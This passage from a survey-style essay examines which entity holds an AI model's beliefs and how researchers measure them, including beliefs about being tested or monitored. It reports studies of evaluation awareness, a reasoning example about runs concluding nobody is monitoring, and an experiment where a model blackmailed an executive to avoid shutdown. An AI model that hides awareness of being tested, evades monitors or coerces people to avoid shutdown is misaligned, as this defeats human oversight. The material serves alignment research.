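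Someone who still wants to attribute the belief to the weights could use an access table with a row for each conversation. The two statements about the shop would then come from two fragments of one mind. But David Lewis eventually combined his two pictures of Princeton and corrected them, which conversations running in parallel normally can't do. *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being* (Shanahan, 2025) discusses systems in which such conversations have no access to one another's memories. Fragmentation is interesting largely because of what happens when fragments are combined, and these can be combined only if someone pastes one transcript into the other or the product carries memories between conversations.

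### The conversation

Chalmers identifies the believer with a virtual entity tied to the memory of a conversation. He calls this entity a thread, a series of runs in which each run receives the conversation so far from the one before it. The hardware is a poor candidate because a company may process one message in New York and the next in Texas, and a single chip may serve many conversations at once. Chalmers compares threads to the separate work and home selves of one person in the television series *Severance*. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors?* describes another of his comparisons, an online shopping cart, which remains one cart even though several computers around the world may maintain it.

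Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman reach a similar view from interpretationism. They look for an entity whose behavior can be predicted from a fairly simple set of beliefs and desires, without dividing the system more finely than they need to. A whole model's behavior is too varied to predict this way, but one can often predict what comes next in a single conversation by assuming that the system wants to be helpful, honest and harmless, and to pursue whatever the prompt tells it to.

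The philosopher Jonathan Birch thinks that no single AI participant lasts through even one conversation. He imagines a clinic where patients see a different doctor at each appointment, and each doctor reads a full transcript of the earlier ones. We wouldn't say that the patients had been seeing the same doctor. If Birch is right, a model that outputs "test" in one message and "real" in the next may not have contradicted itself, because a different entity produced each message.

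*Are LLMs persisting interlocutors?* replies that the doctors have different brains and different lives outside the clinic, while successive steps of a conversation use the same weights and text. A fairer comparison would be a doctor whose brain is reset to the same state before every appointment.

Beckmann and Butlin have a more technical reply. As a model reads or writes each token, it stores numbers that later steps can look up. In the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, the prediction that follows the first 100 tokens draws on 64,000 of these links to earlier positions. Some of them carry information that isn't in the transcript. When Claude was given a line of verse ending in "grab it" and had to write a rhyming one, a representation of "rabbit" became active before Claude wrote the first word of the new line, and it then influenced the words leading up to the rhyme. A model could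 likewise represent that a shop looks fake, write nothing about it, and use that information several sentences later.

A different model can't use these stored numbers, and some products switch models in the middle of a conversation. The new model has to read the transcript and work everything out again. Suppose the first model suspects, without saying so, that the shop is fake, and its replacement takes the shop to be real. On Chalmers's view, one believer has changed its mind, while on the virtual instance view, which Beckmann and Butlin prefer here, a second believer has taken over. Their description seems better, because the suspicion disappeared without being reconsidered.

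Congdon suggests a more extreme case, in which software alternates between two models at every token. He expects the text would still be coherent. If so, it is hard to say what the thread believes beyond what the text states.

### The character

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) attributes beliefs to the character, arguing that a model has none of its own but can play characters who do. Its example is a model whose training ended before Argentina won the 2022 World Cup and which says that France are the champions. On this view, the model is playing a knowledgeable person from 2018, who would believe this, but doesn't literally believe it itself. Gemini's trouble with the date fits this description fairly well, since a knowledgeable person from 2024 who was handed a newspaper from 2026 might suspect a hoax.

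Shanahan and colleagues also give the example of twenty questions. A chatbot says that it has thought of an object, answers the questions, and finally names the object. If the user regenerates that last answer, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that also fits every earlier answer, so it had never settled on one. They suggest repeated sampling as a way to tell invention from honest error, since invented answers vary much more than honest errors do. A researcher could also resample the answer to whether the shop was real. If half the answers from the same point in the conversation are "yes" and half are "no", it would be misleading to quote one of them as what the model had thought all along.

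Shanahan and colleagues were writing about base models and were unsure how well the metaphor would apply after fine-tuning. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) proposes that models learn to simulate many characters in pretraining, and that post-training then brings out and refines one of them, the Assistant.

Beckmann and Butlin call a character of this kind a persona, meaning a stable set of dispositions that a model returns to and that is recognisable in other conversations. Some of their evidence comes from an experiment that fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code. This narrow training seems to have brought out a whole character, because the resulting model gave hostile or deceptive answers to half of a set of questions unrelated to code, while models trained on secure code never did.

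In a small experiment of their own, they used a conversation that had led the open model Qwen 3 32B to describe itself as conscious. They shifted the activations stored from the model's earlier replies towards the Assistant, without changing the text. They then asked the model who it was, ten times with each set of activations. The answer was always "ghost in the machine" with the original activations and always "language model" with the edited ones. A character's self-description can therefore depend on stored activations as well as on the transcript.

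A change of persona seems to affect a model's beliefs more than playing a role does. One study that Beckmann and Butlin cite found that a model's internal representation of what is true stayed largely intact when it played a historical figure such as Darwin, but changed more broadly when narrow fine-tuning altered its character. This suggests another explanation for why the model made a backup and later called the shop a test. The belief that the shop was real may have belonged to the maintenance engineer, and the belief that it was a test to the Assistant playing that role. This is a guess, because the study did not examine whether models recognise tests.

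One of the two ways to treat personas as believers is the instance-persona view, on which a new mind begins whenever the character changes within a conversation. Compare Phineas Gage, the railway worker whose personality changed after an iron rod went through his head. We usually say that he survived as a different sort of man, partly because he kept his memories. A model's new character also keeps access to what the old one had stored, so it is a little odd to call it a new mind.

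On the model-persona view, the Assistant is one mind wherever the same model produces it. That mind may then believe in one conversation that the shop is a test and in another that it is real. Beckmann and Butlin reply that this is no stranger than a person believing different things at different times, since different experiences explain the different beliefs. Their reply works if one conversation contained clues that the other lacked, but less well if both began with the same prompt and their reasoning diverged by chance, because then the only difference in "experience" is what the model itself wrote.

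The model-persona view also needs a persona to be the same thing from one conversation to the next. Shuaizhi Cheng's *Persona Without Substrate* (2026) disputes this, reporting that in two small models the directions researchers would identify with a persona did not line up across settings. *This Is So Claude!* (2026) adds that finding a way to control a trait such as sycophancy does not reveal where one mind ends and another begins. *Fictionalism about Personas* argues that a persona is a fictional character the model generates, which would make its beliefs no more real than Hamlet's. A fictionalist can still use those beliefs to predict what the model will do, as a reader can use Hamlet's beliefs to predict what he will do.

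### Choosing a believer for a purpose

None of these arguments is decisive, and there may not be a single right answer. Shanahan illustrates this with the word "I". When a chatbot says "I am still learning, and our interaction will help me to improve", "I" has to refer to something that outlasts the conversation. But if a user complains about what it said in another window, it can reasonably answer "I never said that", where "I" refers only to the current conversation. People move between these uses without confusion, and researchers can too if they say which one they mean.

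To predict or explain what an agent does, we should attribute the belief to the single run that takes the action. The agent that deletes the records acts on the information in its own conversation, and another copy's beliefs about the shop don't affect that action unless the two communicate.

Developers who want to change a belief through training need to think about the weights, because training cannot correct the conversation in which a mistake occurred, only make similar mistakes less likely in later ones. Rates also describe the weights, or a population of runs. Claude Opus 4.6 rarely mentioned that it was being evaluated, but in each run it either did or didn't. "It usually recognises tests and rarely says so" therefore describes what the weights tend to produce, and does not imply that the model recognised a test and kept quiet in any particular run.

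A plan that takes several runs requires the beliefs it depends on to recur in each run. Suppose an agent's plan requires ten separate runs to conclude that nobody is monitoring them, and each has a 90% chance of doing so. All ten will reach that conclusion only about 35% of the time if the runs are independent, but 90% of the time if they always agree. They probably won't be fully independent. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) branched a model's reasoning and found that runs with the same weights tend to hold similar beliefs but can drift apart as they reason. Notes passed from one run to the next could also keep them in agreement, though a monitor might read the notes.

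Whether a model plans to resist changes to its weights depends partly on what it takes itself to be. Shanahan and colleagues point out that a character that wants to survive might try to protect its hardware, all the running copies or only the current conversation. The belief that an episode will change its weights gives a model a reason to resist only if it cares what happens to those weights after the conversation ends.

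### Contradictions within one stretch of reasoning

If each conversation counts as a separate believer, many apparent contradictions become disagreements between conversations. Gemini 3 Pro accepted the date in one chat after looking it up and dismissed its search results in another. Other apparent contradictions occur within a single conversation. Gemini 2.5 apologised for getting the date wrong and, in the same reply, still placed April 2025 about a year in the future. One version of o3 wrote about "the evaluation" and then "the training environment" in a single piece of reasoning, although it may only have been using the words loosely.

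Splitting the believer further would also remove these cases, but it would create other problems. One could follow Birch and treat each step of the computation as separate. But making a backup takes many steps, and a belief that lasted only one step could not explain why the model finished the backup. One could also say that the character changed halfway through a paragraph, but that needs evidence apart from the contradiction itself, such as a shift in the activations associated with the persona. Otherwise any inconsistency could count as two characters disagreeing.

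A passage can mention both possibilities without being inconsistent. A model may write "this could be a test" and "this could be real" because it is unsure, or say one and then the other because it has changed its mind. The hard case is a single plan that relies on both. Suppose the model at the shop plans to skip the backup because the customers are imaginary, but also to email those customers an apology because they will be upset. The weights, the conversation and, as far as anyone can tell, the character are the same throughout.

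## Inferring beliefs from answers and choices

An inconsistency is easy to recognise within a single plan, such as one that treats a shop's customers as both imaginary and upset. Usually, though, a model gives an estimate in one place and makes a decision in another, and it is hard to tell whether the same belief explains both. Smolin and Wilder test whether a single number, representing the model's degree of belief, can predict all of its answers and decisions about a case. This gives interpretationists a way to measure how well a belief predicts behaviour.

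### One hidden number for each case

Researchers give a model the age, weight and medical history of a patient who may have chronic kidney disease. In separate conversations, they ask how likely the disease is, whether to screen the patient, and whether to accept a bet that the patient has it. If the model has a stable degree of belief about this patient, its answers should be consistent with one another. Smolin and Wilder call this degree of belief z, a number between 0 and 1. Nobody observes z directly, so they estimate it from the model's responses.

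For a yes-or-no decision, where a = 1 means yes, they assume that:

logit Pr(a = 1 | z) = α + β × logit(z)

Pr(a = 1 | z) is the probability that the model says yes when its degree of belief is z. The logit of a probability p is ln(p / (1 − p)), the natural logarithm of the odds. It is 0 when p is 50%, positive when p is higher and negative when p is lower. The number α describes how readily the model says yes to a particular prompt, and β describes how strongly its decision depends on what it believes. α and β depend only on the prompt, and z depends only on the patient.

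Suppose that α is 0 and z is 0.73, so that logit(z) is about 1. If β is 4, the right-hand side is about 4, and the model answers yes in about 98% of such cases. If β is 0.5, the right-hand side is about 0.5, and the model answers yes in only about 62%. A model with a high β almost follows a rule, while one with a low β often answers no in cases it considers likely.

The model is equally likely to answer yes or no when logit(z) equals −α/β. If β is 4 and α is 5.5, that happens when z is about 20%, which would be a sensible threshold for recommending a cheap test.

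The method works only because the equation is restrictive. One number with enough decimal places could encode all of a model's answers, so a sufficiently flexible formula would fit any behaviour. Smolin and Wilder require β to be positive, so a stronger belief always makes the model more likely to answer yes. They also assume that the probabilities the model states scatter around z, which gives z the scale of a probability.

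The study used 500 cases from each of three domains. In the first, the unknown was whether a patient had kidney disease. In the second, it was whether a certain player was a werewolf in Werewolf, a game in which players with secret roles try to expose one another. In the third, it was which of two conditions in a social science experiment had produced the higher average result.

Each case came with 16 prompts. Three were questions about how likely the unknown was, answered with a number or one of five options, and the other 13 required a decision. Twelve of those 13 presented four decisions, each framed in three ways. For example, in one prompt the rule was to screen the patient if the probability of disease was at least 20%. In another, missing a case was four times as bad as screening a healthy person. In a third, a bet won four points if the patient had the disease and lost one point otherwise.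 If z is the probability of disease, the bet is worth taking when 4z is greater than 1 − z, so the threshold is again 20%.

### How well one number predicts

Smolin and Wilder fitted the equation for nine models on some cases and tested it on others. They estimated z from the three likelihood answers and used it to predict the 13 decisions, then did the same in reverse. Their main measure was the share of pairs of cases that the predictions ranked correctly, where guessing gives 0.5. For yes-or-no outputs, this equals AUROC, a common measure of how well a classifier separates two groups.

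The most capable models scored between 0.8 and 0.95, and the predictions explained 60–90% of the variation in their outputs. Less capable models scored much lower. For the strongest models, the predictions stayed accurate when the researchers fitted the equation on two domains and two ways of presenting the decision, then applied it to the third of each. This is good evidence for an interpretationist, who wants beliefs to predict behaviour in new circumstances.

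Weaker models were also more sensitive to wording. They often needed a higher z to accept a bet than to make the equivalent decision in another form, an effect that largely disappeared in the strongest models. Smolin and Wilder suggest that weaker models still have degrees of belief but do not hold them as probabilities. For the best models, a single stated probability achieved over 90% of the predictive performance of all the other answers combined, so asking a capable model what it believes appears to be a good way to find out, at least for questions about kidneys and werewolves.

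A fragmented model might use one degree of belief when it estimates and another when it decides. Smolin and Wilder checked for something like this by giving each case two hidden numbers instead of one. The predictions were almost exactly as good across all 27 combinations of model and domain.

This result is evidence against a split between estimating and deciding, but not against the kind of fragmentation that matters most for safety tests. Nearly all of the prompts explicitly directed the model to the unknown and told it to reason before answering. In an access table, they would all belong in or near the row for being asked directly. The experiment did not test what a model does when the unknown matters but nobody has raised it.

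Smolin and Wilder used the branching experiment to test whether z belongs to the weights or to a particular run. They had two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, reason about 30 cases from each domain, five separate times per case, without telling them to settle on a number. After each piece of reasoning, they asked for a probability five times. About half of the variation in the answers to a given case depended on which piece of reasoning preceded the answer.

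They then collected 20 pieces of reasoning per case and gave all 16 prompts after each one. An answer was a better predictor of other answers given after the same piece of reasoning than of answers given after a different one, sometimes by a wide margin. It still predicted the latter to some extent, presumably because the weights and the case were the same. A researcher who wants to know what a particular run believed should therefore copy the conversation after the model has reasoned, because starting again from the original prompt would produce a related but separate run, which may reach another view.

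### Running the test on "I am being monitored"

None of the three domains concerned the model's own situation. A model could be consistent about kidney disease, which appears in thousands of its training documents, but inconsistent about whether anyone is reading its transcript.

To run the test on "I am being monitored", researchers could write 500 tasks for a coding agent that differ in their clues about monitoring. One might include a notice that staff review the logs, and another a setting that keeps no records. The researchers would copy each conversation 16 times and continue each copy differently. In eight copies, they would ask about monitoring, for example by asking the agent for the probability that somebody is checking the episode or by offering it a bet on that. In the other eight, they would not mention monitoring, but would give the agent a chance to use a password it should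 not use or to falsely claim that it had run a slow test.

The table shows four possible results, with invented scores on the same scale as before.

| Answers predict other answers | Conduct predicts other conduct | Answers predict conduct | Likely interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | One belief about monitoring guides both |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 | Fragmented: one degree of belief when asked, another when acting |
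| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 | A belief that the agent reports but that does not affect its conduct |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | No stable belief about monitoring |

In the fragmented case, two hidden numbers would predict much better than one. But the second number might measure general caution rather than a belief about monitoring, since a cautious agent would both avoid the password and run the slow test. Researchers could check by changing only the clues about monitoring and seeing whether the second number changes.

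Another difficulty arises with agents but not with patients. The researchers record every copy of every conversation, so the agent is in fact always monitored. The method can still work, because it estimates z from the model's responses and doesn't need the true answer. But an agent that realises it is in an experiment may give a high probability in all 500 cases, which would leave almost no variation to predict.

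### What a model's report can leave out

A stated probability may summarize a model's beliefs well but still omit something. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) test for this without assuming the model has specific preferences. They require only that the stated belief contain all the information about the unknown that the model uses to decide, and that its decisions shift in a consistent direction as the stated probability rises.

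Suppose a model says that each of 100 patients has a 30% chance of heart disease, and then diagnoses the disease in some of them. If those patients turn out to have it more often than the rest, the model's decisions drew on information that its stated probability left out. Researchers ran this test on four medical tasks, using GPT-5 at two levels of reasoning effort, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout. All 16 combinations of task and model setup failed, but most of the failures were small. Adding the model's decision to its stated probability reduced the error in predicting the true diagnosis by about 15% on average for Llama and 5–6% for the others.

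Decisions usually followed the stated probabilities in a consistent direction. This was clear in nine of the 16 combinations, and only one clearly went the wrong way.

The same method could help to find models that recognise more tests than they report. Testers would mix real conversations with simulated ones and ask the model, in a separate copy of each, how likely the conversation was to be a test. Among conversations given the same probability, they would then check whether the model behaved better in the actual tests. If it did, its behaviour would seem to depend on clues that its stated probability didn't reflect.

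Passing would prove much less. Yamin and colleagues point out that a model passes if some roughly rational agent with the stated belief could have behaved the same way. A sophisticated enough model could also pass while deliberately misreporting its beliefs.

A model's account of why it made a choice seems less reliable than its estimate of a probability. In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) had models choose between two drugs, policies or pieces of software, each rated low, medium or high on four attributes such as safety and efficacy. They worked out how much weight a model gave to each attribute from its past choices, and these weights predicted 80% of its new choices. But when models named the most important attribute, they picked the one with the most influence, according to these weights, only 61% of the time.

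The explanations were not random, since the models almost never named the symmetry of a drug's packaging when it was one of the four attributes. Some of the mismatches may also come from errors in the weights, which were wrong about a fifth of the choices. Even so, if an agent says it was careful because it might be in a test, its claim about the reason deserves more doubt than its claim that a test was likely.

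The reason may also appear after the model has settled on an action. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b navigate a small grid with a key and a locked door. They interrupted its reasoning at many points and made it choose a move immediately. In the median case, its preferred move stopped changing about halfway through the reasoning. If other agents decide similarly, a remark about being tested that appears near the end of the reasoning may not have affected what the agent did.

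### How deep a belief goes

In all of these experiments, researchers had to infer what the model believed, but they can also train a model on a false claim and see how far the claim spreads. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) did this with 24 false claims, ranging from plausible news to obvious nonsense. For each one, they trained a copy of Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 invented documents that treated the claim as true and an equal number of ordinary web pages. For comparison, they tried a persuasive system prompt and direct edits to the weights.

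"Believe It or Not: How Deeply Do LLMs Believe Implanted Facts?" uses the term "belief depth" for how closely an implanted fact behaves like something the model really learned. One part of belief depth is generality, which means the model uses the fact in tasks that don't mention it. For example, a model taught that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F had to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a bakery and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. Another part is robustness. To test it, the researchers told the model, "You were just finetuned on something false", asked it to find the error in a text that contained the false fact, and had a second model argue against the fact over four turns. They also looked at the model's activations.

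Models that had only read the fact in a prompt used it widely but often gave it up when challenged. Direct edits rarely carried over to other tasks. Training on documents worked best, and most of the resulting beliefs survived the challenges, apart from some of the most absurd. In a separate test with Qwen3-32B, having the model reason for longer made little difference.

The exceptions are the most useful cases for thinking about fragmented belief. One model had learned that gravity follows an inverse-cube law, so that doubling the distance between two objects cuts the force to an eighth instead of the correct quarter. It used this false law to solve physics problems, but when Slocum and colleagues asked it to critique a text that stated the law, it identified the law as false. A tester who had used only one of these requests would have reached a confident but misleading conclusion about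 what the model believed.

An access table describes this model well, listing the inverse-cube law under solving problems and the correct law under criticising a text. A simpler explanation for part of the result is that asking for the error in a text reveals that there is one. But models usually failed to reject the more plausible implanted facts when given the same hint, so the hint can't be the whole explanation. Perhaps the correct law appeared so often in pretraining that a hint was enough for the model to retrieve it.

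Robustness is harder to interpret than generality, because models also give up claims that they almost certainly learned properly. In *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026) chose five well-established claims, including that 2 + 2 = 4, that the Earth is not flat and that Madrid is the capital of Spain. They argued against each one for 20 turns, using only appeals to friendship and general arguments for scepticism, with no evidence about the claims themselves.

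All 16 models tested, eight from October 2025 and their eight successors from February 2026, eventually endorsed a false claim or suspended judgment. The newer models held out longer and were better at resisting appeals to friendship, but they gave in to arguments that a system trained on text cannot really know anything. The standard for giving in was lenient, since one run in five was enough, and no human volunteers were put through the same conversations.

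Sokol and colleagues conclude that these claims did not work as core beliefs, meaning commitments that the model protects because so much else depends on them. They accept that a model may only have been accommodating the user. A model that had just agreed that 2 + 2 = 5 would probably still do other sums correctly, though the experiment did not check this. Similarly, if a few turns of argument lead a model to withdraw its claim that it is in real use, that is weak evidence that it never believed the claim. A fairer test would compare how long it defends that claim with how long it defends the claim that Madrid is the capital of Spain.

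### Facts supplied in the prompt

Training a new model for every false fact is slow, so Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, tried to make a single model that would believe whatever its prompt contained. They trained Qwen3-8B on documents about many different facts, putting each document's fact in a marked place in the system prompt. They then tested the model on facts it had not seen in training.

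A response counted as showing belief only if the model acted on the fact and never mentioned that it came from the prompt. On simple questions, the share of such responses rose from 9% for the original model to 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after training on 10,000. The beliefs were less robust than those from training on one fact at a time, especially when a user told the model twice that it was wrong.

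A further round of training rewarded the model for using the fact without mentioning the prompt, and this raised the rate again. But Sutradhar and Roger note that the reward also covered the chain of thought, so it may have taught the model to hide where the fact came from without making it believe the fact any more.

They also tried facts about the model's own situation, in a scenario where an email assistant learns that an executive is about to shut it down and is having an affair. With no added fact, a larger model they had trained in the same way used the affair to blackmail the executive in 13 of 120 runs. When they told it that the scenario was a real deployment, the count was 8, 13 or 20, depending on where the statement appeared in the prompt. These differences are too small to show a clear effect. Without the added fact, the model had suggested that the scenario was a test in only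 five of 120 runs, so it may already have taken the scenario to be real.

An instruction about goals had a clearer effect. When the system prompt told the model to put practical results ahead of ethical concerns, it used blackmail in 23 of 60 runs, compared with 11 of 60 when it had no stated goal. Three other goals did not raise the rate.

For facts of this kind, the researchers measured only whether the model's behaviour changed. They do not claim that the model believed any of these facts, because it may just have gone along with what it was told.

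### Separating what a model believes from what it wants

A model's beliefs are even harder to infer when its behaviour stays the same. Suppose researchers tell an agent that nobody is monitoring it, and it keeps working as carefully as before. It may not believe them. It may believe them but have reasons for working carefully that don't depend on being monitored. Or it may believe them but fail to use that belief when choosing what to do.

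These possibilities have different implications for safety. An agent that doesn't care about monitoring should be just as careful when it really is alone. One that didn't believe the researchers may become careless once it finds better evidence that nobody is watching. One that failed to use the belief may be careful until something reminds it of that belief.

Choices alone cannot establish what an agent believes, as the earlier example of an agent that wants points shows. Its expected loss from a shortcut is its credence in monitoring, p, times the penalty, L. That loss is 1.8 points if p is 0.9 and L is 2, and also if p is 0.2 and L is 9. An agent that is nearly sure it is being watched but only mildly worried about it will therefore make the same choices as one that thinks it is probably alone but dreads being caught. Both will take the shortcut if it earns more than 1.8 points and refuse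 if it earns less, so researchers cannot tell them apart by varying the reward.

Smolin and Wilder's equation has the same limitation. If we add some amount c to logit(z) in every case and subtract β × c from each prompt's α, every decision remains as likely as before. The decisions therefore show which cases the model ranks as more likely, but not the probability it assigns to each. Only the stated probabilities fix the level of z, and only if the model reports them honestly.

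Bets can help, because they replace whatever the agent cares about with stated points. If the agent accepts a bet that wins one point when it is monitored and loses four when it is not, its credence in monitoring should be above 80%, however much it fears being caught. This assumes the agent cares about the points and takes the bet seriously. The bet also measures the agent's credence when somebody has asked about monitoring, which may differ from the credence it uses while working.

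Yamin and colleagues describe a deeper form of the problem. Suppose an agent is careful whenever its instructions mention an audit. It may take the audit as a sign that somebody is watching, or it may just like to be careful around the word "audit". If its preferences can depend on such clues, they can explain any behaviour without any belief about monitoring. The researchers assume that preferences do not depend on the clues. They treat as belief any part of a model's decisions that carries information about the unknown fact, because no observation of behaviour could show that it was preference.

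There is good evidence that models sometimes fail to use what they know. In three of the grid-world failures that Okcu and colleagues describe, gpt-oss-20b walked into a wall even though, when asked, it correctly reported that the way was blocked. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) finds a similar gap between beliefs and actions even after a model has stated its estimate.

Okcu and colleagues also tried to measure this gap. They estimated what the model believed about its position from its activations, and what it wanted from its choices. They then calculated how much value each move lost compared with the best move given those beliefs and wants. Reasoning reduced the average loss from 0.47 to 0.27, on a scale set by the estimated values, even though the estimates of the model's position became less precise. Reasoning seems to have helped the model act on what it already knew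 rather than learn more about its position.

But their estimate of the model's goals was rough. After the model had reasoned, the estimate predicted its next move only 45% of the time in positions the researchers had held back, compared with 25% for guessing among the four directions. Some moves that looked like failures to use a belief may have been sensible moves towards a goal the researchers had not identified.

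## Reading beliefs from internal activations

When researchers ask a model whether it is being tested, the question itself may introduce that possibility. If they infer its beliefs from its choices instead, they have to guess its goals. Activations can help because researchers can record them while the model works, without asking it anything. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, argue that studying activations suits language models better than the methods economists use on people. A model has no use for money won in a bet, but researchers can read and change any number inside it and run the same input again.

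### How a linear probe works

Researchers usually read beliefs from activations with a linear probe. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) built one from 16 pairs of prompts. The prompts in each pair set the same task, but one includes wording such as "You are talking to a real user" and the other includes wording such as "You are talking to an AI evaluator".

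The researchers ran each prompt through the model and recorded the activations at the prompt's last token. They did this separately at each layer, or stage of the model's computation. If a(x) is the list of numbers recorded for prompt x, the average difference over n pairs is:

v = (1/n) × the sum of [a(real-user prompt) − a(evaluator prompt)]

Dividing v by its length gives a direction, v̂, of length 1. A new prompt's score is the projection of its activations onto that direction, a(x) · v̂, computed by multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results. A high score means the activations resemble those for the real-user prompts.

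Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but an invented example with two numbers and two pairs shows the method.

| Pair | Real user | AI evaluator | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (6, 2) | (1, −1) | (5, 3) |
| 2 | (4, 5) | (1, 2) | (3, 3) |

The average difference is (4, 3), which has a length of 5, so the direction is (0.8, 0.6). A new prompt with activations (5, 0) scores 0.8 × 5 + 0.6 × 0, or 4.

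Next, the researchers score prompts they did not use to build the probe. Suppose three real conversations score 5, 4 and 2, and three benchmark questions score 3, 1 and 0. The conversation scores higher in eight of the nine possible conversation-question pairs, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. An AUROC far below 0.5 would mean the probe separates the two groups but ranks them the wrong way round.

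This procedure finds the average difference in activations between two sets of prompts. Any two sets will differ somehow, and nothing in the procedure is specific to belief.

### Four criteria for a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four criteria for calling an internal representation belief-like: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A representation can meet each criterion to a greater or lesser degree.

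Accuracy requires a representation to be mostly right about things the model should be expected to know. This is awkward to apply to "I am being tested". Researchers usually label benchmark questions as tests and records of real conversations as real use. But replaying a real conversation in a laboratory is not real use, so strictly speaking every prompt in the experiment is part of a test. A probe that matched all the labels would be tracking where the text came from, or perhaps what a sensible model would conclude from it. Herrmann and Levinstein considered requiring reasonable beliefs instead of true ones and decided against it, mainly because reasonableness is harder to check, but it seems the better standard for this belief.

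Coherence means that the representation respects logic and does not depend on wording. A model that represents "I am being tested" as true should represent "I am not being tested" as false. One early truth probe was over 80% accurate on a set of common facts but only 40–60% accurate once Herrmann and Levinstein added negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France". Researchers also need to choose the right negation. "I am deployed" is not the negation of "I am being tested", because a developer can test a deployed model.

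A uniform representation can be read in the same way whatever the subject. A single probe should therefore detect whether the model recognizes a test, whether the test is an exam question, a harmful request or a staged office drama. If the direction stays the same but its sign flips from one subject to another, Herrmann and Levinstein count that as a different way of reading the representation.

The last criterion, use, requires the model's output to depend on the representation as it would on a belief. This is easy to test for grammatical features. If researchers change the representation of "people" from plural to singular, the model should predict "is" next instead of "are". It is harder to say how the output should change if they alter the representation of "I am being tested", because that depends on the model's goals.

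A model could therefore distinguish test prompts from ordinary ones without believing that it is being tested. For example, it could sort a file of prompts into benchmark questions and real requests, and represent the origin of each one, using general knowledge about the texts but having no self-locating belief about being tested.

### What probes have found

In *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) studied only Llama 3.3 70B and scored their probes on 400 prompts from the Situational Awareness Dataset, labelled as testing or deployment. The probe that generalised best had an AUROC of 0.816, compared with 0.517 for a random direction, 0.584 for prompt length and 0.598 for the number of special characters. The same probe classified every prompt in an insider-trading scenario as a test, along with most prompts in two of the three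 other deception tests. They took this as a sign that such tests look artificial to the model.

*Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Su and colleagues, 2025) applied the same method to 15 models, the largest with about 260 times as many weights as the smallest. Larger models tended to have higher probe scores, and the researchers proposed using this trend to forecast how aware future models would be of being evaluated. They left Qwen models out of the main analysis because their scores did not fit the trend.

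Heidari and colleagues asked whether a probe also predicts what a model says. They used six open models from four families and tested each probe on 100 real conversations from WildChat and 100 prompts from MASK, an honesty benchmark. They repeated this with ten different samples. In every model, the AUROC was above 0.7 at the best layer, compared with an average of about 0.5 for random directions.

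The result for one of the six, Nemotron, is hard to interpret. Its probe exceeded 0.7 only in the earliest layers. When the researchers averaged the scores over all the tokens in a prompt, the middle and late layers did separate MASK from WildChat, but in the opposite direction from the two benchmarks used to set the threshold. Uniformity is supposed to rule out this change of sign.

To measure what the models said, Heidari and colleagues collected three responses to each of 1,000 MASK prompts. GPT-5.4 scored each response from 0, for no sign of awareness, to 3, for changing the answer because of that awareness. In every model, at least 93.9% of responses scored 0. The rank correlation between these scores and the probe's scores was below 0.19 in size at every layer of every model, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect relationship.

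That figure makes the relationship look weaker than it is. When nearly all responses score 0, even a perfect probe cannot produce a high correlation. If a share p of responses all get the same score above 0 and the rest score 0, the highest possible correlation is √(3p(1 − p)). For Qwen3-32B, p is about 5%, so the maximum is roughly 0.39, and the observed 0.188 is almost half of that. For Nemotron, p is 0.17% and the maximum is about 0.07.

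The comparison with random directions is stronger evidence against the probes. The best random direction for Qwen3-32B reached 0.134, so a large part of the probe's 0.188 may have nothing to do with evaluation. The only other probe to beat its random baseline was Olmo3-7B's, which scored 0.159 against 0.124. The task was hard, though, because all 1,000 prompts came from a single benchmark and the probe had to distinguish tests from other tests.

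The scoring of models' responses has problems too. When Heidari and colleagues rescored the responses with looser instructions, the share with any sign of awareness rose from 3–6% to 57–67% for the fine-tuned Olmo models. They read 80 responses that had scored 0 under the original instructions and at least 75 out of 100 under the looser ones. Only four explicitly mentioned evaluation, and most of the others were about playing an assigned role, so the stricter scores are probably more accurate.

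### Training stages and steering

Olmo 3 is useful for studying training because its developers released versions from several stages. In both sizes that Heidari and colleagues tested, the base model's activations already separated test prompts from conversations. The separation improved after supervised fine-tuning and then stayed about the same. The direction separating the two also hardly changed after that stage. Its cosine similarity between any two later versions was at least 0.998, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. Its similarity to the base model's direction was 0.72 for the smaller model and 0.83 for the larger.

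A base model has not been trained to speak as one particular assistant, but it can still learn that exam questions and chats are different kinds of document. Its early separation of the two is therefore more likely to reflect knowledge about texts than a belief about itself. Fine-tuning may turn that knowledge into such a belief, and the models did start to mention evaluation more often. In the larger one, the share of responses scoring above 0 rose from 0.9% in the base version to 6.1% in the final one. But AUROC would also rise if fine-tuning had only sharpened the distinction between kinds of text.

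The researchers also steered four of the models along the probe's direction. Pushing towards evaluation raised the average score for voiced awareness by up to 1.5 points in Qwen3-8B, 0.7 in the smaller Olmo and 0.2 in the larger one. Results for Qwen3-32B were erratic, and stronger steering sometimes made it return nothing. Pushing towards real use did not reliably lower the scores, which were already close to 0.

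So the direction can affect what some models say about being evaluated. That counts towards the use criterion, but a direction that encoded only the topic of evaluation would probably do the same, just as a direction for boats might make a model talk about boats. Heidari and colleagues describe random-direction controls for classification and correlation but not for steering, so it is also unclear how much of the effect depended on this particular direction.

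### Format, topic and wording

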